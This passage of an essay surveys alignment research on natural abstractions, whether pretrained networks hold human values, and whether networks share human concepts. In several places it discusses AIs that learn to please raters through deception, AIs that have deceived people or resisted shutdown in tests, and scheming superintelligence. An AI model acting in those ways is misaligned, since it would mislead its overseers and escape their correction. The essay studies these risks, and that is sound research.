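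Wentworth and Lorell partly repair this by drawing a new value for each variable from the agent's own probabilities given all the other variables, and using these new values as the latent. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* describes this latent as competitively optimal, meaning there is a limit to how much worse it can be than the best one available. In the channel example, Alice's new latent usually contains the message and Bob's is usually noise, so the two still differ by about a million bits. But Alice and Bob now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what any particular value of the latent would imply about the message. They disagree only about which values are likely to occur. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a similar result for other distributions, but they consider it mediocre because the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

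Rare cases are a problem even when two agents agree completely. The theory averages errors over what the agents expect to happen, so a latent that fails badly with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ can still count as an excellent natural latent. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring future might seek out one of those rare failures.

Requiring a latent to work in many situations could reduce this risk. In *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, Wentworth and Lorell combine several situations with different weights. If a latent is natural for the combination, and stays equally natural when the weights change slightly, then it is approximately natural in each situation separately. They wanted to understand how the redness of a marker and the redness of a car can be the same property. We could similarly look for a latent for welfare that works in good care homes, bad ones and homes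 that sedate everyone. But the guarantee is weaker for situations with smaller weights, and it doesn't cover situations left out of the combination.

### From gases to goodness

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by someone learning the theory, criticizes the theory's examples. Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to gases, dogs, teacups, biased coins and trees. They very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, though concepts like these are a large part of what worries alignment researchers. The essay proposes a standard set of concepts for testing the theory, starting with balls, oranges, dogs in general and a particular dog called Fido, and ending with monogamy and consciousness. It doesn't yet work out the mathematics for any of them.

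Wentworth has a reason to start with physical things. He said on the AXRP podcast that people care about trees and windows and not about most quantum fluctuations, so a good theory of abstraction would enormously reduce the number of possible values to consider. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that everything people care about is a natural latent.

If X_1 is how the brother slept last night and X_2 is how tired he is today, his depression meets neither condition. It doesn't mediate, because a bad night makes him more tired whether or not he is depressed. It isn't redundant, because plenty of people sleep badly without being depressed. The theory works better with larger and more widely separated parts of his life. If X_1 is everything he did in January and X_2 is everything he did in April, there may well be some lasting condition that we could infer from either month and that explains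 most of what the two months have in common. "Depression" could be a fairly good name for it. But his sister also wants him not to be miserable this afternoon, and an afternoon may provide too little evidence for anyone to infer his mood in two independent ways.

The theory can reject latent variables that refer to nothing real, such as ghosts. Suppose the woman in Demski's example thinks her ancestors' moods affect both the creaking of the stairs and the size of the harvest. If she and the AI agree that the creaking and the harvest are in fact unrelated, no informative variable can be redundant across the two, so the ancestors' moods fail the test. This failure is the kind of error message Wentworth wanted from a translation method.

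Other concepts are hard to share because they depend on facts about people. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* doubted that "chair" is natural, because stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats are physically very different. They belong together because a person can sit on each one, so the concept depends on human bodies and purposes. *A visual guide to natural latents* contrasts tulips with what counted as polite in Victorian society, which an outsider couldn't learn from a few examples. Politeness might still be natural for a learner who had seen enough of Victorian life, since the theory makes naturalness depend on the data. The guide makes the same point about tulips, whose colour would no longer help identify them if someone painted them all blue.

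Researchers also disagree about how the theory is likely to fail for values. Yudkowsky worries that an AI might share none of our reflective concepts, while Steiner worries that there will be too many natural concepts close to human values.

An AI might have a latent for deception that translates perfectly into ours and still not know which deceptions we would condemn. Another commenter pointed out that ant traps deceive ants, but we don't usually call the person who sets one dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ourselves as communicating with ants. The commenter feared that a superintelligent AI might think of us in the same way. Others discussed war, where an ambush is deceptive but many people hesitate to call it dishonest. Luring the enemy out with a white flag is different, because both sides benefit from being able to surrender. One of them argued that "dishonest" already includes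 a judgment that the behaviour is bad.

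## Why might a pretrained model already hold a usable concept of human values?

The theory of natural latents gives some reason to think that an AI will share many of our concepts, but it doesn't show whether the AI will pursue them. In *Alignment By Default* (August 2020), Wentworth argued that ordinary training might also lead it to do so. He considered what would happen if developers continued to add data and computing power and keep whatever worked, and put the chance of getting an aligned AI without any special effort at about 10%.

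The argument has three steps. First, a network that learns to predict the world forms a simple internal representation of human values. Second, when developers train it further on rough labels of what people want, the easiest way for it to fit the labels is to use that representation. Third, the AI pursues something better than the labels, because the labels were a rough guide to the representation it has learned to use.

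### Why prediction might produce the concept

A real network can't keep track of everything, as a simulation of every molecule would, so Wentworth expects it to rely on natural abstractions. These let it predict distant things without tracking every detail.

Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. He argues that a concept can be a natural abstraction even if it describes something evolution put together by accident. Trees are an example, because the concept "tree" covers what you can learn about one tree from another. He thinks "human" works the same way, although human values came from rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Since values are a property of humans rather than separate objects, he compares them to the branching pattern of a tree, which is part of the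 information that the concept "tree" carries.

A commenter on his later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) gave a more direct reason. Treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them, so a good predictor of human behaviour should have variables for those goals. It might even have a variable for what people would want if they thought longer. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps you predict the mistakes students will make on it. Likewise, a network would better predict people's clumsy attempts to say what they ideally want if it represented what they were trying to describe.

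Another reader objected that what people pursue is often very different from what they call their values. The commenter replied that a good predictor would represent both, since people's ideas about themselves affect what they do. That seems right, but it makes the next step harder, because the network would then contain at least two variables that could reasonably be called "values", and later training could pick up either.

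### How rough the labels have to be

As with Demski's bridge-building AI and ARC's reporter, the rule "predict what the raters will say" always fits the ratings at least as well as the rule "report what is good for people". Wentworth suggests that noisy ratings might help. With enough noise, the two rules fit about equally well, and the network may settle on whichever is easier to build from what it has already learned. It could then use its existing model of human values as a proxy for the ratings, which are themselves our proxy for those values.

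For this to work, the labels have to be good enough to indicate values but too noisy to reveal how people produced the labels. Wentworth warns that there may be no data that meets both conditions.

A made-up example shows what the window depends on. Inspectors visit care homes and mark each resident "well" or "not well", and half the residents are in each group. In 1% of cases, appearances fool the inspector. Separately, inspectors tick the wrong box by accident with probability q. The learner has two candidate rules, that the marks follow the residents' welfare or that they follow the inspectors' impressions, and it is biased toward short rules. Suppose picking out welfare from the network's existing concepts takes 100 bits of description, and picking out the inspectors' impressions takes 150, because that rule also has to cover what fools them.

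A mark disagrees with the resident's real welfare with probability

e = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)

Let h(p) be the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. On average, each mark provides 1 − h(e) bits of evidence for the welfare rule over guessing, and h(e) − h(q) bits for the impression rule over the welfare rule. The learner adopts a longer rule once the evidence for it exceeds the extra length.

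| Accidental errors (q) | Marks needed to find welfare | Marks after which impressions win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 620 |
| 20% | 380 | 4,200 |
| 40% | 3,600 | 43,000 |

Noise does help by keeping the window open longer. Without accidental errors, the window closes at about six times the number of marks that opened it, and with 20% errors it closes at about eleven times. Doubling the errors again adds very little. In every row, the learner eventually learns to model the inspectors if it has enough data.

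The number of bits needed to model the inspectors matters more. A network that has read a great deal of human writing probably has a good concept of what an inspector would think. If the impression rule were only 4 bits longer than the welfare rule, then at 20% errors the welfare rule would not be the better choice for any number of marks. Real training doesn't add up bits like this, and nobody knows how complex each rule really is for a large network. But the example suggests that pretraining could undermine the second step by the same process that makes the first step work.

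Wentworth expected most training objectives to miss the window, because even a little data would distinguish them from human values. He hoped people would try many objectives and keep the AIs that seemed to do what they wanted. But this selects for seeming to behave well, which is another proxy, so he expected deception to be the main way of failing, even if nothing in the system intended to deceive anyone. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of success, assuming the first had succeeded. Multiplying by the first step's 70% gives 7–14%, which is consistent with his overall estimate of about 10%.

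### Why the result could beat the labels

If both steps succeed, the AI has a basically correct model of human values and pursues those values. Wentworth compares this with two deliberate approaches to alignment. Inverse reinforcement learning, at least in the forms he has in mind, fits a utility function to people who may not have one. HCH imitates a person who can consult a huge hierarchy of assistants, so at best it is as well aligned as that hierarchy would be.

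The difference could grow when AIs help design their successors. An AI that tries to look helpful would probably build one even better at looking helpful, while an AI that pursues human values would have no reason to pass on that kind of error. It could still make ordinary mistakes, and people could not be sure which kind of AI they had. Wentworth put the chance of long-term success at perhaps half of his 10%.

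Kosoy, who also reviewed this essay, thought the comparison was too favorable to Wentworth's approach. Kosoy argued that inverse reinforcement learning can also use a pretrained model, and that it wouldn't need to assume a utility function if researchers knew what type of object human values are. Wentworth replied that he was only comparing the best case for each method as people usually formulate it.

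Kosoy was more interested in whether developers could use the idea on purpose than in whether alignment might happen by default. Suppose an AI receives a constant stream of observations but only an occasional label. If the rule behind the labels is very complicated in terms of the raw observations but simple in terms of the model that predicts those observations, the AI can learn most of what it needs from the observations and will need only a few labels. Kosoy was confident that someone could make this argument rigorous, and it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to neural networks.

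Even if the AI needs fewer labels, it still needs some, along with a correct account of how they relate to values. Kosoy illustrates how this could go wrong with a "Truman show" hypothesis, in which the user is an alien with completely different values who is pretending to be human. This hypothesis predicts everything the user does as well as the ordinary one, so no observation counts against it.

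Kosoy worried that such a hypothesis might contain an agent that would predict accurately to gain influence over the AI. Wentworth thought this agent would lose influence each time it made a worse prediction to serve its own ends. Kosoy answered that one such prediction might be enough if it led the AI to do something irreversible.

### What the 70% was about

Kosoy had taken Wentworth to mean that human values are a natural abstraction. Wentworth replied that nearly everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs, such as trees and people. He was confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values, because they vary far more between cultures than the category "tree" does.

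In another discussion, he explained that the 70% had been for the claim about inputs together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that he would now say at least 85%. This doesn't quite match the original sentence, which was about a simple representation of human values. The corrected claim is easier to believe, but it gives less support to the later steps. An AI might have excellent variables for pain, friendship and liberty, but it would still have to learn from the labels how much each one matters and what to do when they conflict.

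Kosoy pointed out that values would still be simpler to express in those variables than in raw data, and Wentworth agreed. But in the care home example, the window opens later if welfare needs a longer description. If the inspectors' impressions still take 50 more bits to describe than welfare does, the window at 20% errors disappears once welfare takes more than about 1,100 bits, roughly the length of two sentences of plain text.

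### Understanding values and caring about them

Language models soon provided some evidence. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. In an old essay by Yudkowsky, you ask a genie to get your mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out. GPT-4 has enough common sense to understand that you want her out safely.

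Barnett was writing about value identification, the problem of producing a function that rates how good any outcome is. An AI that understands human values doesn't by itself solve this problem, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gives its judgments openly, so Barnett thought developers would soon be able to ask a successor about any outcome and use its answers as the function. He expected those answers to be about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI's researchers had expected AIs not to understand them.

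He also collected evidence that MIRI had considered this hard. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger have replied that their main fear was never that AI would fail to understand human values. Soares recalled people arguing that an AI could of course learn about values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". He thinks most of the alignment problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and that choosing the target is a much smaller part. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought since 1996 that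 superintelligences would have trouble modelling reality accurately. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* records in a footnote Bensinger's concession that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early.

Some of this dispute may come from two meanings of "human values", as one participant suggested. Barnett meant roughly what you find out by asking people. MIRI's researchers often mean what people would want if they knew far more and thought for far longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. MIRI's side replied that a language model's picture of human judgment might be a worse target for a superintelligence than a careful human being would be, because small errors about how people reflect could grow into large differences in the final goal. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgment,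 and said the early essays hadn't demanded it either.

Barnett seems right that MIRI's writers treated specifying values as a serious difficulty of its own, and that language models made part of it easier. But the function he describes judges a description of an outcome. If the description is wrong, as with the fake diamond in ARC's vault, the judgment will be wrong too. To apply the function to the world itself, someone would first have to solve ARC's problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows. Barnett's argument is good evidence that pretraining produces an accessible concept of ordinary morality, but much weaker evidence about whether further training turns that concept into a goal.

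### Alien concepts and bad aim

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth tried to find the one belief that explained most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis.

When Wentworth assumed that the hypothesis was false, he reached Yudkowsky's conclusions. If a faithful translation of human concepts into an AI's own terms were too long to fit inside the AI, nobody could give it human values. It also couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would keep whatever matched its own idea of "humans", and might replace us with something that used fewer resources. Wentworth considered a 99% chance of doom reasonable in such a world, and gave about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky was basically right.

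Yudkowsky replied with a less extreme view. He wouldn't be surprised to find a recognizable concept of electrons in an AI. He expects human and AI concepts to differ more when they are about action, and most when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them. For example, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it. An AI might have nothing like our sense of effort, and instead sort problems by which of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky thinks that human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) are both heavily reflective.

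Readers questioned whether values are reflective in this sense. They pointed out that you can describe what an animal species values without sharing its feelings, and that an AI could presumably learn what humans find easy to understand by studying humans. A defender answered that much of what people want concerns their own experiences, such as joy and pain, and control over their own futures. Both points can be true. An AI could learn our reflective concepts as facts about us, as an anthropologist learns another culture's idea of politeness. But it wouldn't use them to think about its own affairs, so they might be less prominent in its model and harder to find.

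Another reader argued that an AI with completely alien concepts couldn't read our science books, would need decades to rediscover what is in them, and would be bad at manipulating us. This is a good reply to the extreme case in which nothing translates, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's actual view that an AI could share our concepts of physics and still lack our idea of a good life.

Yudkowsky's other objection, which he called entirely separate, was that machine learning may be unable to aim an AI reliably at what its developers intend, even if there is a fairly short mapping from that to the AI's own concepts. He guessed that most of the disagreement was about this. Wentworth doubted that, because he didn't expect this kind of training to aim an AI reliably either. He hoped to use other methods, such as finding the part of a system that searches for plans and redirecting it. Neither of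 them therefore gave much support to the second step of the 2020 argument, though Wentworth had never given it more than a 20% chance.

### How human an AI's motives need to be

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares again argue that current methods will produce AIs with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training, and that these drives will be catastrophic in a superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts parts of this argument but questions both its premise and its conclusion.

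The book compares training to natural selection, which favored ancestors who spread their genes but produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't have made humans care about genetic fitness directly, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean during pretraining, before anyone rewards it for being honest or helpful. It could understand these concepts without caring about them, but having them early makes it more likely that they will shape its motives. This argument is close to Wentworth's second step, but it doesn't require noisy labels.

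Carlsmith also argues that if bizarre behaviour from a chatbot is a sign that alignment is hard, then good behaviour in unfamiliar situations should be a sign that it is easier. When AIs have deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, they have mostly done so for reasons a human can follow, such as finishing a task. He knows of no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal. But he thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current AIs would look very strange if we fully understood them.

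Carlsmith's main argument is that strange motives needn't be fatal. An AI that optimizes the whole future needs a goal that is almost exactly right, but Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to build that kind of AI. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and the most important motives for this concern actions rather than outcomes. For example, an AI with a rule against lying checks whether what it is about to say is a lie. It won't lie now even to prevent itself from telling five lies later, because its rule isn't to minimize the total number of lies.

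Motives like this can tolerate more error. An image classifier's concept of a cat may differ considerably from a person's, and tricks that wouldn't fool a person may fool the classifier, but it can still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI's concept of lying would only have to give safe results in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets.

This makes the pointers problem smaller, but "lying" and "following the instructions" are latent variables too, and someone still has to get the AI to use roughly the right ones. Carlsmith admits that an AI pursuing a long-term goal might find harmful plans that its concept of lying doesn't cover. This would be worse if the AI's concepts were unlike human ones, because people would find it harder to predict what they cover. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than us, although he is more hopeful than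 Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

### The debate in 2026

Many researchers who are worried about future AI think well of current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current models "pretty well aligned", though he is still very worried about later systems. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would want, but he thinks it is close. MIRI is much more pessimistic. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues argue that superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build it with anything like current methods.

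In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) describes how Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with almost everyone who studies language models about why scheming AIs might be built. Those who study language models may fear scheming AIs too, but they usually expect competitive races, careless programmers or bad actors to produce them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect scheming AIs because they think nobody knows how to build any other kind. Byrnes sympathizes with both sides, but agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence will probably be ruthless unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough in alignment.

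In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes grants that Claude's apparent niceness is some evidence in favour of current language models, but he expects future AI to be of a different type, which will pursue its goals with complete indifference to whether people live or die. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he adds that the larger and less pessimistic group of worried researchers, who put the chance of extinction between 5% and 50%, don't expect this by default. If Byrnes is right, this limits how far we can extend Wentworth's argument, because even a language model that had learned human values perfectly would tell us little about the systems that matter most. Those systems might have an excellent concept of human values and use it only as information about people who could obstruct their goals.

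### What evidence would bear on each step

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett and two co-authors, 2025) complains that there is no standard argument for doom to respond to. Its title makes the stronger claim that no evidence could count against such predictions. Wentworth's argument is easier to test because each step implies something researchers could look for.

For the first step, researchers can compare the concepts of networks with different designs and training data, and check how simply each network represents them. Concepts such as "tree" or "pain" test only the claim about inputs. To test the original claim, researchers would need to find a compact representation of how people weigh such things against each other, and show that it works across cultures. On Yudkowsky's view, the networks' concepts should match human ones well for physical objects, less well for action and least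 well for reflective concepts. If reflective concepts matched as well as physical ones, that would count against his view.

Testing the second step requires labels with known faults. Researchers could fine-tune a pretrained model on ratings from people who are sometimes fooled, then test it on cases where they know both the truth and what the raters would say. If Wentworth is right, the model should report the truth within some range of noise. Repeating the experiment with more ratings would show whether the model eventually switches to predicting the raters, as the learner does in the care home example. Good answers in everyday conversation can't settle this, because reporting the truth and predicting the raters produce the same answers there.

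The third step is the hardest to test because it concerns what happens when an AI optimizes hard in situations its raters never saw. Researchers could test whether a model's judgments stay better than its labels as another system searches for outcomes that the model rates highly. They could also test whether the model acts on those judgments when it has a goal to pursue and nobody is checking. To address Byrnes's objection, they would have to repeat these tests on AIs that learn mainly by pursuing goals rather than by predicting human text.

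## Do trained networks form the same concepts as people?

If "tree" and "car" are natural abstractions, networks with different designs and training data should form these concepts independently, and the concepts should resemble the ones people use. Researchers can test both predictions without settling questions about values, but the results still matter for aligning values. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems must share the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values.

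### Measuring similarity

A network turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and inputs with similar content tend to get embeddings that lie near each other. Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs each one places close together. They don't match the embeddings number by number, because each network starts from random settings and the 300th number in one has no particular relation to the 300th in the other.

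One common way to compare two networks is to count shared neighbours. For example, a network trained only on images embeds 1,024 photographs from Wikipedia, and a language model embeds their captions. For each photograph, such as one of a red sports car, we list the ten other photographs with the closest embeddings, then the ten captions closest to the car's caption. If two items are on both lists, the car scores 2/10. The similarity of the two networks is the average score over all 1,024 items. It would be 1 if they always gave the same neighbours, and about 0.01 if they were unrelated, since two random lists of ten rarely overlap.

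### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to argue that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of one world, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same structure behind them.

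Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision networks better, although they had not been trained on images. The best match scored 0.16, so the two networks shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

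"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that different networks should converge on similar representations, partly because few representations work well for many tasks, so a network that has to do more tasks has fewer options. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best option, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also prove convergence for an idealized world. Consider a network that learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity it gives them approaches, up to a constant,

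log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If lemons appear with yellow things four times as often as chance would predict, the similarity of "lemon" and "yellow" is log 4. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Then pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions do, and a network trained on either gets the same similarities. Colours roughly follow this pattern. Huh and colleagues worked out how similar colours are from which pixels occur together in photographs and from which words occur together in text, and both arrangements resembled the one people perceive.

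Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. They suggest that networks can converge only as far as their data contain the same information.

### Translation without paired examples

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that networks that embed text can be matched to each other much like two maps of the same island with no place names. If the coastline is irregular enough, you can turn one map until it fits the other, and then you know which village is which.

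Jha and colleagues' method learns to map embeddings from each network into and out of a shared space, without data on which embeddings correspond. A separate network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that it can't distinguish. The translator also has to return each embedding close to its starting point after a round trip and roughly preserve the distances between texts. They trained it on a million short passages for each network, with no passage in common.

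They then translated the embedding of a new text and looked for the closest match among 8,192 candidates from the other network. Three of their five text networks were built on the same earlier model and matched almost perfectly even without translation. Between networks built on different models, matching without translation was no better than chance. With translation, the right text came first in 82% to 100% of cases.

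This is encouraging for the pointers problem. In de Blanc's circular corridor, several translations fitted equally well because all the squares looked alike. The meanings of ordinary texts evidently form a much less regular shape, so their geometry alone can determine the match.

But the training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. For one pair of networks, cutting one network's passages from a million to 50,000 lowered accuracy only from 92% to 81%, but cutting them to 10,000 lowered it to 1%. The translators also did much worse on medical records, which were very unlike their training data. Between networks built on different models, they ranked the right record first in only 1% to 60% of cases. With a network trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from almost zero to 72%. Nobody has a million embeddings of a person's thoughts, so the method can't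 translate directly between a person and an AI.

### Retesting the convergence

Some similarity scores are high even for unrelated networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to the size of the networks. Suppose two unrelated networks give each input d_x and d_y independent activations, all scaled to vary by the same amount. With n inputs, the squared covariances between the two sets add up on average to

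d_x d_y / (n − 1)

rather than zero. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure of overall similarity, is built from this quantity. With 768 activations in each network and 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.43 out of 1. Activations in real networks are correlated, which lowers the figure, but wider networks still look more alike than they are. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match.

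To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that each picture went with a random caption, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above the level of the shuffled pairs. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall similarity disappeared. Different networks still tended to place the same items near each other, but they didn't agree on how far apart those items were.

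Even the shared neighbours depend on the size of the collection. A collection of a thousand photographs may contain only a handful of cars, so two networks will list the same ones because there are few others to list. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million items. An image network could then find cars in the same pose, while a language model found captions about the same make of car. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the harder test alone doesn't explain the fall.

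The score stayed about the same when Koepke and colleagues let the list of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1% of all items. So vision networks and language models share broad categories, but they arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail isn't the main reason for the difference.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether better language models continue to get closer to vision networks. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by how well the models predicted ordinary text, but it levelled off when they used tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

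These results are evidence against the claim that all networks are approaching one representation, but weaker evidence against the claim about ordinary concepts. Two people can share the concept "car" and disagree about which of a million cars is most like yours, and most everyday nouns name broad categories. But sharing a category doesn't settle its borderline cases, and an AI that optimizes hard may well end up among them.

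Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that their average CKA fell from 0.864 before training, when their settings were still random, to 0.612 after it. The paper attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture, and finds that most of the convergence after training is in the layers that process the input rather than those that work out an answer. Network size inflates CKA, so the figure for untrained models probably overstates how much they have in common, but it still shows that a high score needn't mean two networks have learned the same thing about the world.

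Philosophers have a further objection that would apply even if the similarity were perfect. If a network has an internal state that is active for every horse and also for cows seen at dusk, that state could represent "horse" or "horse or cow at dusk". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence can't solve this disjunction problem without an account of what determines a representation's content. Two networks trained on the same data could both have learned the second concept. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic explanation, because the underlying pattern of events isn't a representation and so representations couldn't converge on it.

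### Everyday categories in models and people

For the pointers problem, whether networks share concepts with people matters more than whether they share them with each other. A language model will classify a car as a vehicle, but that fact appears many times in its training text. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) therefore also asked questions that people rarely write down, such as whether an olive is a vehicle. They took their objects and categories from Rosch and Mervis's classic psychology study, tested every object against the wrong categories as well as the right one, and compared the models' answers with people's.

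Some models put "words" among vehicles and clothing, and counted several vegetables as fruit and items from other categories as weapons. Not every difference is a mistake, since a botanist also calls a cucumber a fruit. But a person who asks for a bowl of fruit doesn't want cucumbers, so an AI could be right about botany and still misunderstand the request.

That defence doesn't work for counting "words" as a vehicle, though perhaps the models were treating it as a metaphor, since words carry meaning. Rane and colleagues report that the mismatches also led to problematic behaviour with implications for safety. A system told to keep weapons out of a building, for instance, could fail if it didn't draw the boundary of "weapon" roughly where its owners do. However, the answers are indirect evidence about what is inside a model, because it might have a good internal variable for vehicles and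 still answer a strange question badly.

Language models give much more uniform answers than people when naming examples of a category. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 language models with published records of the first answers people gave for categories such as four-footed animals and precious stones. Across 14 categories, the most popular answer accounted for 75% of the models' responses but 34% of people's, and the two groups had the same favourite in five categories. Still, 92% of the models' responses matched an answer that at least one person had given. The procedures for people and models differed, so the exact gap is uncertain.

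A model can look more human than it is because it varies less than people do. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) compared one model with individual people on 25 socially sensitive concepts. The model varied less than people did on all 25, and on 22 of them it was closer on average to any given person than people were to one another.

Part of this closeness may be a statistical effect of averaging. Suppose people's views of a concept scatter around an average with variance σ², and the model always gives the average. The expected squared distance is then σ² between the model and a random person, and 2σ² between two random people. The model would be closer to each person than other people are on average, without understanding anybody especially well. This hardly matters for most words, but it matters more if an AI is supposed to act on what a particular, atypical person means.

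Models and people differ in another way on abstract concepts. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), both listed properties of such concepts, and the models gave far more verbal associations and far fewer inner states and emotions. Their overall numbers of social and sensory properties were closer to people's, but they often attached these properties to different words. Although the models came from different companies, they resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so networks can form similar concepts that still differ from ours.

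### How cleanly concepts sit inside networks

Even if a network has a concept that people would recognize, researchers still have to find it. For years, this was hard to do by examining single neurons, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an early vision network, InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated features in the same ones. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to separate these mixed features.

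Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they misread the evidence. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer had made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata thinks the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

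Cammarata extends the claim to language models and estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if you count positive and negative activations separately. Other researchers have found supporting evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown that a language model's neurons describe its computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. When Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%.

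Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* in November 2026. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) summarize it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, and its output means roughly the same thing from layer to layer. However, the network's knowledge of a fact is spread over many neurons. In their own tests, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons that seemed to respond to harmful text. These neurons detected it better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

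Critics think the conclusion goes too far. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, while Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), posted by inneratom-ai, repeated the test on 23 open models, switching off their weak neurons. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number used for each piece of text grew about twentyfold. Even if each of thousands of active neurons has a simple job, explaining what they do together could still be very hard.

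A neuron can also be clean without matching a human concept. If Cammarata is right about the V shape, that neuron detects one feature that we can describe, but the feature is neither "cat" nor "car". Someone looking for "cat" would have to find out how the network combines the V shape with the other features it detects. So cleaner neurons make a network easier to read, but we would still have to translate its concepts into ours.

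### Systems that know more than people

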